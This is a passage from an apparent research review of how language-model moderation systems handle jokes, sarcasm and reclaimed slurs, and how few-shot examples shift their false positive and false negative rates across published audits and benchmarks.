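GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", a common exaggeration in comments on music. Claude and Gemini flagged the meme-like remark that somebody "ain't even real". All three models flagged a comment comparing a video to a memorial for Cobain, which the reviewers had read as a remark about style. Gemini also sometimes flagged expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself".

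The three models mostly made different mistakes. They produced 580 false positives in total, counting a comment once for each model that flagged it, but only 12 harmless comments were flagged by all three. A platform that removed a comment only when all three flagged it would wrongly remove about 0.3% of the harmless ones. It would also miss at least 28% of the harmful comments, because Claude missed that many by itself.

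Muminovic chose videos on which more than a fifth of the comments in a pilot sample were abusive, so precision would be lower on most channels. If only 2% of comments were harmful, GPT-4.1's precision would be about 31%, assuming its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The false positive rate may also change, since ordinary comments could be easier or harder to judge than those under a video where people are already fighting.

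Yue's audit is closer to everyday traffic because it covers whole comment threads from news sites. Claude Haiku flagged 18.8% of the comments that the crowd considered harmless and caught 65.1% of the toxic ones. With a threshold that made it flag only as many comments as the crowd did, these rates fell to 5.2% and 36.6%. Without the threshold, Haiku's false positive rate was over eight times that of Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, but the comments, prompts and annotators all differed, so this doesn't show that Claude models have become stricter.

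### Tests that label humour

None of the audits so far gives a false positive rate for jokes. Measuring one requires a set of harmless jokes, labelled as jokes, and a count of how many the system flags. Researchers more often count how many of the system's errors involved humour, which doesn't show what share of harmless jokes it flags.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested a language-model detector on 766 posts from Reddit communities about AI. It wrongly flagged 32 of 654 non-toxic posts, and 7 of those 32 were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks people made about themselves. This count alone does not show how often the detector misjudges such posts, because the error rate depends on how many of them the sample contained. Seven errors would be 35% of 20 such posts but only 3.5% of 200.

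Tests that do label humour separately are scarce. The most useful is by Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, who collected 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic text jokes and had seven annotators sort them into safe and harmful. They report accuracy and recall, from which the false positive rate follows. GPT-5.2 judged 90.3% of the English jokes correctly, or about 1,806. Its recall accounts for about 959 correct verdicts on harmful jokes, leaving 847 on safe ones. Since there were 917 safe jokes, it must have flagged about 70. The same calculation for other models gives:

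| Model | Safe English jokes flagged | Harmful English jokes caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 35% |

GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse in Arabic, where it flagged about 12% of the safe jokes. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised for Arabic, flagged about three quarters of them.

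Most of the English rates are low, but the safe jokes were easy to classify. Under the annotation guideline, a joke is safe only if it has no sexual, violent, racial, religious or disability-related themes. One safe joke is a pun about a man who fears elevators and is taking steps to avoid them. The annotators gave the explicitly harmful label to a joke about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard. Many platforms would allow that joke, so flagging it there would be a false positive, but in this test the flag counts as correct. The collection therefore has few of the borderline jokes for which over-restriction matters most, and the rates in the table are probably lower than they would be for all the jokes a typical platform permits.

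*When Jokes Cross the Line* (Johns, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise humour. It labelled 1,211 short YouTube videos, about half of them humorous, and gave several models the transcripts. The models correctly judged whether a video was humorous between 50% and 58% of the time, while always answering "not humorous" would have scored 50%. But the transcripts left out facial expressions, timing and images, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately. A model that misses a joke may also not flag it, so these figures don't directly measure flagging.

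*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes a better source of test material, HaHackathon, a collection of 10,000 texts, each rated by 20 people for humour and offensiveness. Researchers could select texts on sensitive subjects that raters found funny and inoffensive, and measure how often current models flag them. Without more tests of this kind, nobody can say with confidence whether models flag jokes more often than equally harmless serious posts, whether they misjudge irony more often than friendly teasing, or whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

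### Abuse in the form of a joke

The same systems also miss many jokes that people use to hurt each other. In the YouTube test, GPT-4.1 did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", addressed to a creator. Claude did not flag "Send this man back to Arkham", which refers to the asylum in the Batman stories. Of the 24 toxic posts that the detector missed in the Reddit sample, 10 were sarcasm or mild derision.

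Hartmann and colleagues found the problem in all five commercial services. Implicit hate, which in their scheme includes hateful jokes and sarcasm, made up 19% to 28% of the codes they gave to missed items. The services gave weight to pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave", even when the sentence around them was contemptuous.

Systems that rarely flag harmless posts can be especially prone to missing harmful ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Four guard models had lower rates, but they could miss more harmful content of the kinds their documentation doesn't cover. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model that also raised few false alarms, passed a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children "should not be allowed in public schools".

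Gemini 3 Pro shows the same trade-off with jokes. It flagged almost none of the safe English jokes but missed 37% of the harmful ones. Sharshar and colleagues read its answers and found that it often treated a harmful joke as benign fun. A fair test of any instruction to allow jokes therefore has to include cruel ones, such as the comment about the hospital.

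## Reclaimed slurs judged by models and by the communities that use them

Researchers know more about how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs than about how they treat jokes, because members of the targeted groups have labelled collections of posts that use the slurs. Judged by those labels, the systems flag far too many of these posts. But members of the same group often disagree about a post, so it is hard to say how well any system does.

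### Pride, camaraderie and the speaker

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes insular reclamation, as when two women greet each other as "old crones", from pride reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word to express pride and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as many people now do with "queer". A stranger can often recognise pride reclamation from the text alone, as in "Queer and proud since 1987", but more often needs to know who is speaking to recognise insular use.

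Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much judgments of harm depend on who is speaking. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned them into 109 templates with a gap where the slur had been, and filled the gap with different LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% harmful when they assumed the author did not. The definition of harm explains part of this difference, since most of its criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders.

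### Dialect and queer speech in earlier research

Concern about how classifiers treat in-group speech began with dialect. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in every one. The human labels were a likely source of the bias. In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

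Dialect also affects language models' verdicts. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, had a model rewrite 3,000 sentences in five dialects and checked whether the verdicts changed. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 8.5% of the sentences in African American English, but on only 2.3% when a short phrase identified the speaker as African American. British dialect changed 10.5% of its verdicts, so unusual wording of any kind probably has some effect. But across the models, harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the others. Some of the published rewrites read like caricatures, so they are a poor guide to how people write.

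Bias can also enter earlier, when developers train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores the chatbot's candidate answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for matching texts in White mainstream English.

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models on queer speech. With no information about the author, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the posts that would be harmful if an insider wrote them, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful by that standard. These figures imply that it also flagged about 80% of the harmless posts. Telling the models that the author was an insider helped GPT-3.5 a little and Llama 2 not at all. Adding four worked examples with explanations to that prompt cut the implied share of harmless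 posts flagged to about 37% for GPT-3.5, and from about 70% to 22% for Llama 2. The share of harmful posts flagged also fell, to 90% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for Llama 2.

Dorn and colleagues emphasise that no system had an F1 above 0.24 on the 464 posts whose wording made clear that an insider had written them. These low scores are weaker evidence against the systems than they seem, because the published recall figures imply that only about 15 of the posts were harmful, so even a modest number of false positives kept F1 low. Mistral, which had the highest F1, wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless posts but missed two thirds of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts.

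### How far community members agree

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, Christina Chance and six colleagues extended this approach to three slurs: the n-word, which targets Black people; the f-word, here the slur for gay men; and the b-word, which targets women. The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from Twitter, now X, and added texts from existing collections of toxic language. For each slur, they chose 100 texts, using only those that an automatic classifier had rated highly toxic or not toxic. Almost half of the final 300 came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, so the set does not represent everyday use.

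Twenty-one people labelled the texts, six each for the n-word and the f-word and nine for the b-word. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and do not claim that these annotators represent their communities. Each annotator judged whether a text used the slur in a reclaimed way, assuming an insider had written it. They also labelled whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted and its context. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if an insider had written it, and again if an outsider had.

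Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators, even if some answers are missing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha works on the same scale as kappa. The percentages below are shares of all answers given.

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed, if the author is an insider | 73% | 49% | 36% |
| Would report, if the author is an insider | 24% | 29% | 41% |
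| Would report, if the author is an outsider | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Alpha for "reclaimed or not" | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Agreement among annotators, measured by alpha, was no higher than 0.33 for any question about any slur. For the n-word, annotators agreed no better than chance about which posts used it in a reclaimed way. If six people each labeled a random 73% of posts as reclaimed uses, they would be unanimous on about 15% of posts. The annotators were unanimous on between 11% and 13% across the three slurs.

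Annotators disagreed partly because some lacked background knowledge. One read a post saying that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another read it as nonsense. People can also disagree about who belongs to the group reclaiming a slur. One transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, because they considered it a word for gay men who are not transgender.

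To learn what made annotators want to report a text, the researchers trained a model to predict their answers. The model most often used the writer's assumed group, followed by whether the annotator found the slur derogatory and whether the writer had aimed it at themselves. How often the model used a feature is only a rough guide to how much that feature mattered.

The researchers also ran a separate regression on whether annotators changed their answer when the post's author changed from insider to outsider. Annotators who saw pride in an f-word post changed their answer 42 percentage points more often than those who saw no reclamation. The difference was 17 points for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. For the n-word, annotators changed their answer 56 points more often for quotations than for discussions of identity. The researchers describe these results as not statistically significant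 because the sample is small, although their table marks many of them as significant.

The researchers also compared the annotators' judgments with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each text, they took the absolute difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the text, then averaged the differences. For the n-word, the average was 0.42 if the author was an insider and 0.14 if the author was an outsider. Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, so its scores were close to how the annotators would judge an outsider's posts. The averages for the f-word were nearly equal (0.31 for insiders and 0.30 for outsiders), and the average for the b-word was lower for insiders (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22). One f-word post with a large difference was about smoking 20 cigarettes at once; a short form of the slur is British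 slang for a cigarette.

### Nine systems on the same posts

In November 2026, Chance and Chang used the same 300 texts to test whether language models would do better than Perspective. They tested nine systems: Perspective, and four moderation systems paired with general-purpose models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and WildGuard with WildChat).

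The reference label was the majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed. Chance and Chang merged pride and insular use into "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". This is questionable because a post about cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory. The two labels can also overlap. Annotators described the n-word as derogatory in 276 answers but chose "neither" in only 161, so at least 115 of their 600 answers called a use both reclaimed and derogatory. They answered the question about derogatory use without assuming anything about the post's author.

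For the three slurs combined, kappa between each system and the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 did almost equally well. The Omni-Moderation results need some caution because Chance and Chang report labels and written reasons from it, whereas OpenAI documents a service that returns flags and scores.

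WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. But WildGuard is designed for chatbot conversations, and Chance and Chang counted its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory". The test shows that WildGuard is unsuitable for telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, but gives little evidence of how well it does its intended job.

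Llama Guard 3 assigned its hate category to both reclaimed and derogatory posts. For the n-word and the f-word, it flagged even reclaimed posts at high rates. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate and harassment, but it gave many derogatory posts containing the b-word a hate score near zero.

Results were weakest on the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that these systems are worst at interpreting language reclaimed within Black communities. Perspective's high scores for the n-word and the earlier findings on dialect make that plausible, but the kappa values are weak evidence for it. The annotators agreed no better than chance about which n-word posts were reclaimed, so a Black reader outside the study might also have had a kappa near zero. Annotators also called n-word posts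 reclaimed much more often than posts containing the other two slurs. A system that flags slurs indiscriminately will therefore produce more false positives on n-word posts, even if it is equally bad at recognizing reclaimed uses of all three words.

### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang then tested whether a better prompt would help. In the plain prompt, they asked the general models whether the slur was "reclaimed" or "derogatory", without defining either word. The longer prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. It also defined the contexts in which a slur can appear, such as quotation and sarcasm.

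The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had made that assumption when they judged reclamation, but the plain prompt left it out, so models given the plain prompt were doing a different task from the annotators. Any improvement might come from the definitions, from the assumption about the author, or from the new opening line, which described the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant. A fairer test would have included the assumption in both prompts.

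With the longer prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. For each of the three slurs, most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct. Llama 3 and WildChat generally changed more correct labels than wrong ones. The same prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, so a platform would have to test it on the model it uses.

The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common, while specific observations, such as noting that a use of the b-word was playful, became rarer. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became one of the terms most characteristic of explanations for "derogatory" verdicts. Chance and Chang infer that the models were restating the criteria instead of reading the posts more closely. That fits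 the evidence, but a model can repeat a definition and still apply it correctly, as Gemma 2 often seems to have done.

Naming the context of a slur was harder, because the models had to choose among eight categories. With definitions, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%. WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%, well below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it used only three categories.

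Chance and Chang argue that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard cannot be steered in this way. That claim seems too strong for Llama Guard, because its list of categories can be edited. The audit did not test a rewritten hate category.

### Did ShieldGemma learn to tell the two uses apart?

For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang came closer to defining permitted content by adding to its hate-speech policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. They attribute the gain to a uniform fall in its violation scores, in effect a threshold shift.

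F1 is a poor guide here because Chance and Chang treated "reclaimed" as the positive class, so a program can score well by allowing most posts. A program that allowed every post would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma's F1 was lower than that even with the new statement. Its accuracy was no higher than 59%, and combined with an F1 of 0.64, this means that it flagged at most about 55% of the derogatory posts.

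The scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which widened the gap between the two groups by 0.07 in the right direction. The effect also differed by slur. The f-word figures below are estimates from the overall averages, assuming that each slur's share of reclaimed posts matched its share of "reclaimed" answers.

| | Change, reclaimed | Change, derogatory | Gain in separation |
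|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| f-word (estimated) | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| All three | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.07 |

The new statement barely separated the two uses of the n-word and moved the averages for the b-word slightly in the wrong direction, so most of the overall gain in separation probably came from the f-word. "Uniform" is therefore a fair description for the n-word but not for all three slurs together.

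Unequal falls do not prove that ShieldGemma became better at telling the two uses apart, however. The model calculates its score from the values it assigns to the answers "Yes" (y) and "No" (n):

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(y − n)).

If the new statement lowered y − n by 0.55 for every post, a score of 0.50 would fall to 0.37, while a score of 0.90 would fall only to 0.84. These falls of 0.13 and 0.06 match the averages that Chance and Chang observed, but the ranking of posts would not change. If derogatory posts started with higher scores, a general increase in leniency could explain the whole difference.

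Chance and Chang may be right that the statement only made ShieldGemma more lenient, but the two average falls in score do not rule out that it also improved the model's judgement. A researcher could test this by comparing how well the scores rank the posts with and without the statement, for instance using the area under the curve.

All of these results are based on only 100 texts per slur, and the general models are much older than the leading models of late 2026. Chance and Chang tried only one set of definitions. Newer models may follow such definitions better, but they would still have to guess who wrote a post unless the platform told them.

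### Adding information about the author

A platform could try to use the account's profile to tell a model who the author is. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the short biography of the post's author. Adding the biography lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons, and the largest gain was about 0.03 in F1 averaged over the two classes.

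The author's identity may still be relevant. Teams whose scores fell sharply reported that many biographies were generic, with entries such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", and that this extra text obscured useful signs in the post. A reliable statement that the author belonged to the group might have helped more.

A high score achieved without biographies can also be misleading. The best score was 0.90 in Italian and 0.64 in English. Annotators agreed much more in Italian, with an alpha of 0.60 compared with 0.16 in English. But some altered spellings of an Italian slur occurred only in reclaimed posts, and 451 of the 456 test posts containing "trans" were not reclaimed. A system could therefore score well in Italian by learning which words to look for, without taking into account who was speaking or why.

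Using an author's identity can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes predicting identity to improve moderation, because doing so would support surveillance. One interviewee in the study had lost a Facebook Marketplace account and blamed the word "trans" in their profile. Chance and Chang would instead send posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers, and would involve the communities in writing the rules. Reviewers from the community may recognise uses that a model misses, but two of them could still disagree about the same post.

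## Experiments that add labelled examples to the prompt

An operator can add a few labelled posts to a prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Sometimes this helps a lot, as in Gligorić and colleagues' experiment with replies that quote hate. In other experiments, adding examples made models flag more harmless posts.

The effect of adding labelled examples depends on how many there are, which labels they have, how closely they resemble posts with the opposite label, and how the operator selects them. Most experiments change two or three of these at once, and many report only F1 or accuracy instead of reporting false positives and false negatives separately.

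### Examples as typical cases

Adding toxic examples to a prompt may make a language model predict "toxic" less often, whereas adding them to a classifier's training set usually makes it predict "toxic" more often. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model treats the examples in a prompt as exemplars, meaning typical members of a class. If every comment labelled toxic is vicious, the model takes "toxic" to mean vicious and doesn't flag milder insults.

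One experiment used a prompt with a toxicity policy and several examples, and added one more toxic comment, which opened with a homophobic slur. The model flagged 1,441 of 5,000 comments with the original prompt and 1,166 with the extra example, or 19% fewer.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it rests on a single added comment and Mittal and colleagues do not report how many of the lost flags had been correct. The counts are also hard to reconcile with their other results. They describe a test set that is half toxic, and their error rates for the original prompt imply about 2,350 flags on such a set, so the count of 1,441 may come from a different model or sample.

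If the account is right, a mildly rude comment labelled "toxic" should make a model stricter, because it lowers the bar for what counts as toxic. The choice of permitted examples should matter too. If the only posts labelled "allowed" are about gardening and bus timetables, the model may treat blandness as a requirement and flag a joke about somebody's mother-in-law. Labelling a coarse but harmless joke "allowed" should make the model accept a wider range of posts. An operator who wanted fewer false positives would therefore combine examples of extreme violations with borderline posts that are permitted, and would expect to miss more of the subtle abuse. Mittal and colleagues did not test permitted examples in this way.

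Adding examples to the policy made the model stricter overall. It caught 77.4% of toxic comments, up from 73.1% with the policy alone, and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others, up from 13.0%. The average of its accuracy on the two classes hardly changed (80.1% with the policy alone and 80.5% with examples), so the examples mostly lowered the model's threshold for flagging a comment, which makes over-restriction worse.

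### Examples close to the boundary

*Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection* (Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand, 2025) tested whether boundary examples help a model tell similar posts apart. It used three collections in which the harmless sentences are meant to resemble the abusive ones. One contains comparisons such as "You are as smart as a Neanderthal", which has no offensive word. The prompts included ten examples, five abusive and five not, taken from annotation guidelines and earlier papers to avoid revealing the test answers.

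Adding labelled examples to the prompt produced small and uneven gains. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were asked whether each sentence was offensive, and they did better with examples in six of the nine combinations of model and collection, and worse in three. GPT-4's F1, averaged over the two classes, rose from 76.2 to 78.0 on euphemistic insults but fell from 75.9 to 74.9 on comparisons. The largest gain was GPT-3.5's on statements about identity groups, from 64.9 to 72.0. These averages don't show whether the models flagged fewer harmless sentences or caught more abusive ones.

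Gligorić and colleagues had a clearer success, perhaps because their examples all addressed one confusion, between using an insult and quoting it. Dorn and colleagues' four worked examples also sharply reduced false positives on queer speech, but the models then missed more harmful posts. None of these experiments compares boundary examples with ordinary permitted ones while keeping the number and labels the same, so the advice to prefer boundary examples, though sensible, rests more on reasoning than on a direct test.

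### How many examples

Adding more examples soon stops helping. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, asked models to classify 3,000 YouTube videos from their titles. Half were harmful, broadly defined to include clickbait and gambling as well as hate. GPT-4o-mini classified 68.7% of the videos correctly with no examples, 78.2% with eight and 78.1% with fourteen.

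Adding eight examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a collection of hate speech from 77% to about 94%. On toxic comments from Jigsaw, it lowered the model's accuracy from about 75% to 73%, although GPT-3.5 improved on the same comments. The study does not show which kind of error changed. Its recall figures for the video titles are almost identical to its accuracy figures, which suggests that recall was averaged over harmful and harmless items.

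*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters with up to 128 examples for tasks covering one kind of content, and up to 192 for tasks combining several. For toxic comments, Llama-3.1-8B reached its best F1, 0.971, with 64 or 128 examples, depending on how the researchers chose them. When the examples were random, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B did best with only eight. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Llama2-7B, an older model, improved little with four, eight or sixteen examples and tended to classify posts as hate speech.

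### Retrieving similar examples

An operator can write one fixed set of examples, or a program can search a store of labelled posts for those most similar to the post under review. Usually, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then copies the posts with the closest embeddings, along with their labels, into the prompt.

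*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, tested a smaller and a larger version of PaLM 2 on 50,000 comments. Google's human raters had judged that 40,000 of these violated one of four policies and had allowed the other 10,000. Each prompt contained a policy and, in most versions, five examples: three violations and two allowed comments.

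The first figure in each cell is the share of allowed comments that the model flagged, and the second is the share of violations it missed.

| Policy and model | No examples | Hand-picked | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, smaller | 15.5% / 4.9% | 14.7% / 5.2% | 19.6% / 2.2% |
| Hate speech, larger | 16.4% / 3.4% | 15.0% / 4.5% | 12.7% / 5.2% |
| Harassment, smaller | 18.5% / 14.1% | 19.3% / 12.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% |
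| Harassment, larger | 19.3% / 6.3% | 22.2% / 5.4% | 16.1% / 3.6% |
| Violent extremism, smaller | 6.8% / 31.8% | 10.5% / 18.2% | 17.7% / 4.8% |
| Violent extremism, larger | 10.3% / 13.4% | 10.3% / 11.1% | 7.5% / 10.3% |
| Election misinformation, smaller | 3.9% / 3.9% | 4.5% / 0.6% | 14.7% / 0.3% |
| Election misinformation, larger | 1.8% / 1.6% | 1.6% / 1.0% | 0.9% / 2.6% |

Hand-picked examples did little about over-flagging. They lowered the false positive rate slightly for hate speech, but raised it for harassment in both models.

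Retrieved examples had opposite effects on the two models. With them, the larger model wrongly flagged fewer comments under all four policies than it did with hand-picked examples. For harassment and violent extremism it also missed fewer violations, so the retrieved examples must have helped it separate violations from permitted comments. For hate speech and election misinformation, the lower false positive rate came with more missed violations.

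The smaller model wrongly flagged more comments under every policy and missed fewer violations, so it seems mostly to have shifted towards flagging. Every set of five examples contained three violations, and a weaker model might copy the more common label when the examples closely resemble the comment. Thomas and colleagues did not vary the proportion of violations, so this explanation is a guess.

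The models may have been right about some of the false positives. When researchers at Google checked 100 of the allowed comments, they thought 8 might break a policy, and could not judge another 15 without more context. One of these was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which could be a threat or a remark about a video game. The human raters had seen the surrounding conversation, which the models were not given.

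Retrieval also depends on correct labels. When Thomas and colleagues reversed the label of one of the five retrieved examples, the larger model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech and from 90.1% to 86.8% on harassment. The smaller model's fell from 89.1% to 88.4% and from about 86% to 84.7%. They describe the smaller model as more sensitive to errors, but they base this on a comparison with hand-picked examples. The larger model lost more accuracy under both policies when the comparison is with correctly labelled retrieved examples, presumably because it was making better use of the labels. A platform that retrieves examples from its own past decisions could therefore repeat its mistakes, for example by removing a joke because a moderator had wrongly removed a similar one.

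*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports a larger effect but is much weaker evidence. Bateni tested three models of two to three billion parameters on HateCheck, the collection of short paired sentences. The prompts had either no examples or four hateful and four harmless ones, which Bateni chose at random, for variety, or for similarity to the test sentence. Averaged over models and definitions, the F1 for the two classes was 80.7 with no examples, 81.4 with random ones, 81.9 with varied ones and 90.0 with similar ones.

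Across the 36 combinations of model, examples and definition, the models on average wrongly flagged 32.4% of harmless sentences and missed 4.1% of hateful ones. They flagged 62% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it and 36% of those with reclaimed slurs. They flagged 77% of insults aimed at individuals. HateCheck does not count these insults as hate, but a platform might prohibit them as harassment. The best combination, Llama-3.2-3B with similar examples, wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless sentences and missed 3.6% of hateful ones.

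Much of that improvement probably comes from how the test was built. HateCheck generated most of its sentences from templates, and Bateni took the examples from the same collection. For "I hate women", the closest examples included "I despise women", labelled hateful. A model can get such a sentence right by copying the label of a near-duplicate, which it could rarely do with a new joke on a real platform. Bateni acknowledges this problem, and also ran each setting only once.

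In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Kim and Lee (2025) search for examples about similar groups of people as well as examples with similar wording, and report better results than earlier methods. But even plausible examples can make a classifier flag too much. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 flagged 28% of random Bluesky posts with one kind of example and 55% with another.

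### The mix of labels

A program that retrieves the eight most similar posts might return eight violations. The operator can prevent this by requiring four posts with each label, but the evidence conflicts on whether that helps. Zhang, Zhang and Mi found that Llama classified toxic comments well when the similar examples had balanced labels and poorly when they didn't. Bonagiri and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B usually classified video titles more accurately without balancing.

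One possible reason is that the mix of labels is informative. If seven of the eight most similar titles are harmful, the new one probably is too, and forcing a four-four split removes that evidence. But the evidence is only as reliable as the stored labels. If past moderators removed most jokes about religion, most of the nearest examples for a new one will be labelled "harmful".

Examples of other kinds of violation can also cause over-flagging. When Zhang, Zhang and Mi gave Llama examples of toxic comments, spam and negative film reviews and asked it to flag all three as "harmful", its false positive rate was substantially higher than when it looked for each separately, while its recall was about as good or better. They suggest that the mixed examples broadened the model's concept of harm, although the question had also become broader.

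Neither comparison isolates the effect of permitted examples, because balancing the labels also changes which posts appear in the prompt. No study from 2026 appears to vary only the share of permitted examples. Such a study could keep twelve examples in every prompt, raise the number of permitted examples from two to ten, draw all twelve from equally difficult posts, and report both kinds of error.

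### Unblocking a category by example

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, by Zhang, Zhang and Mi, is the most direct test of using examples to tell a classifier what is permitted. It tests whether a hypothetical user who does not mind toxic comments, but still wants to filter out spam and negative film reviews, could change the filter just by showing it a few toxic comments labelled "benign".

In one experiment, researchers filled Llama-3.1-8B's prompt with between 0 and 128 randomly selected examples from the collections of spam and film reviews, with their usual labels. They then added 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 toxic comments relabelled as benign. The success rate was the share of new toxic comments that the model now classified as benign.

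With no relabelled comments in the prompt, the model kept blocking toxic comments. One or two relabelled comments were enough to stop this when the prompt had few other examples, but they worked less often as the number of other examples grew, probably because each text labelled "harmful" strengthened the model's general idea of harm. Four or more relabelled comments worked reliably.

Relabelling examples worked better still when the prompt also stated that toxic text counted as benign. The statement alone unblocked more comments than one relabelled example alone. The success rate was about 0.99 when the prompt contained the statement, eight relabelled comments (6% of the examples) and 128 other examples.

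Llama needed several examples from a category to permit it, but none to block it. In a companion experiment with no toxic comments in the prompt, Llama still blocked more than 98% of the toxic comments it classified once the prompt included enough examples of prohibited spam and negative reviews. An operator who supplies many examples of violations and few of permitted posts may therefore be encouraging over-restriction.

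The permission did carry over to other collections, but more mildly. After the relabelling, Llama wrongly flagged fewer harmless text messages and film reviews, and its F1 on those collections stayed level or rose slightly. Zhang, Zhang and Mi suggest that the relabelled comments had made the model more conservative about calling anything harmful, which resembles a threshold shift. The shift didn't lower F1 here because false positives had been the model's main weakness, but it might do so for a model that already missed a lot of abuse.

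The experiment allowed every toxic comment, so it didn't test whether the model could distinguish a friendly insult from a cruel one, which is the difficult part of classifying jokes and in-group speech. A filter that allowed both "you absolute monster" between friends and a sincere threat would have scored perfectly. The result does show that examples can override a small model's built-in definition of harm. A harder test would permit teasing, still prohibit bullying, and count the errors on each.

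### Examples with reasons

Labels alone may not show a model why a post is allowed. Zhang, Zhang and Mi therefore also tried examples with explanations, on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon. Human annotators had labelled 1,202 of these harmful and 1,798 benign. Llama received 48 examples from either the public collections or other Mastodon posts. In one version, each Mastodon example also included an explanation of its label, written by DeepSeek-V3, which was given the correct label.

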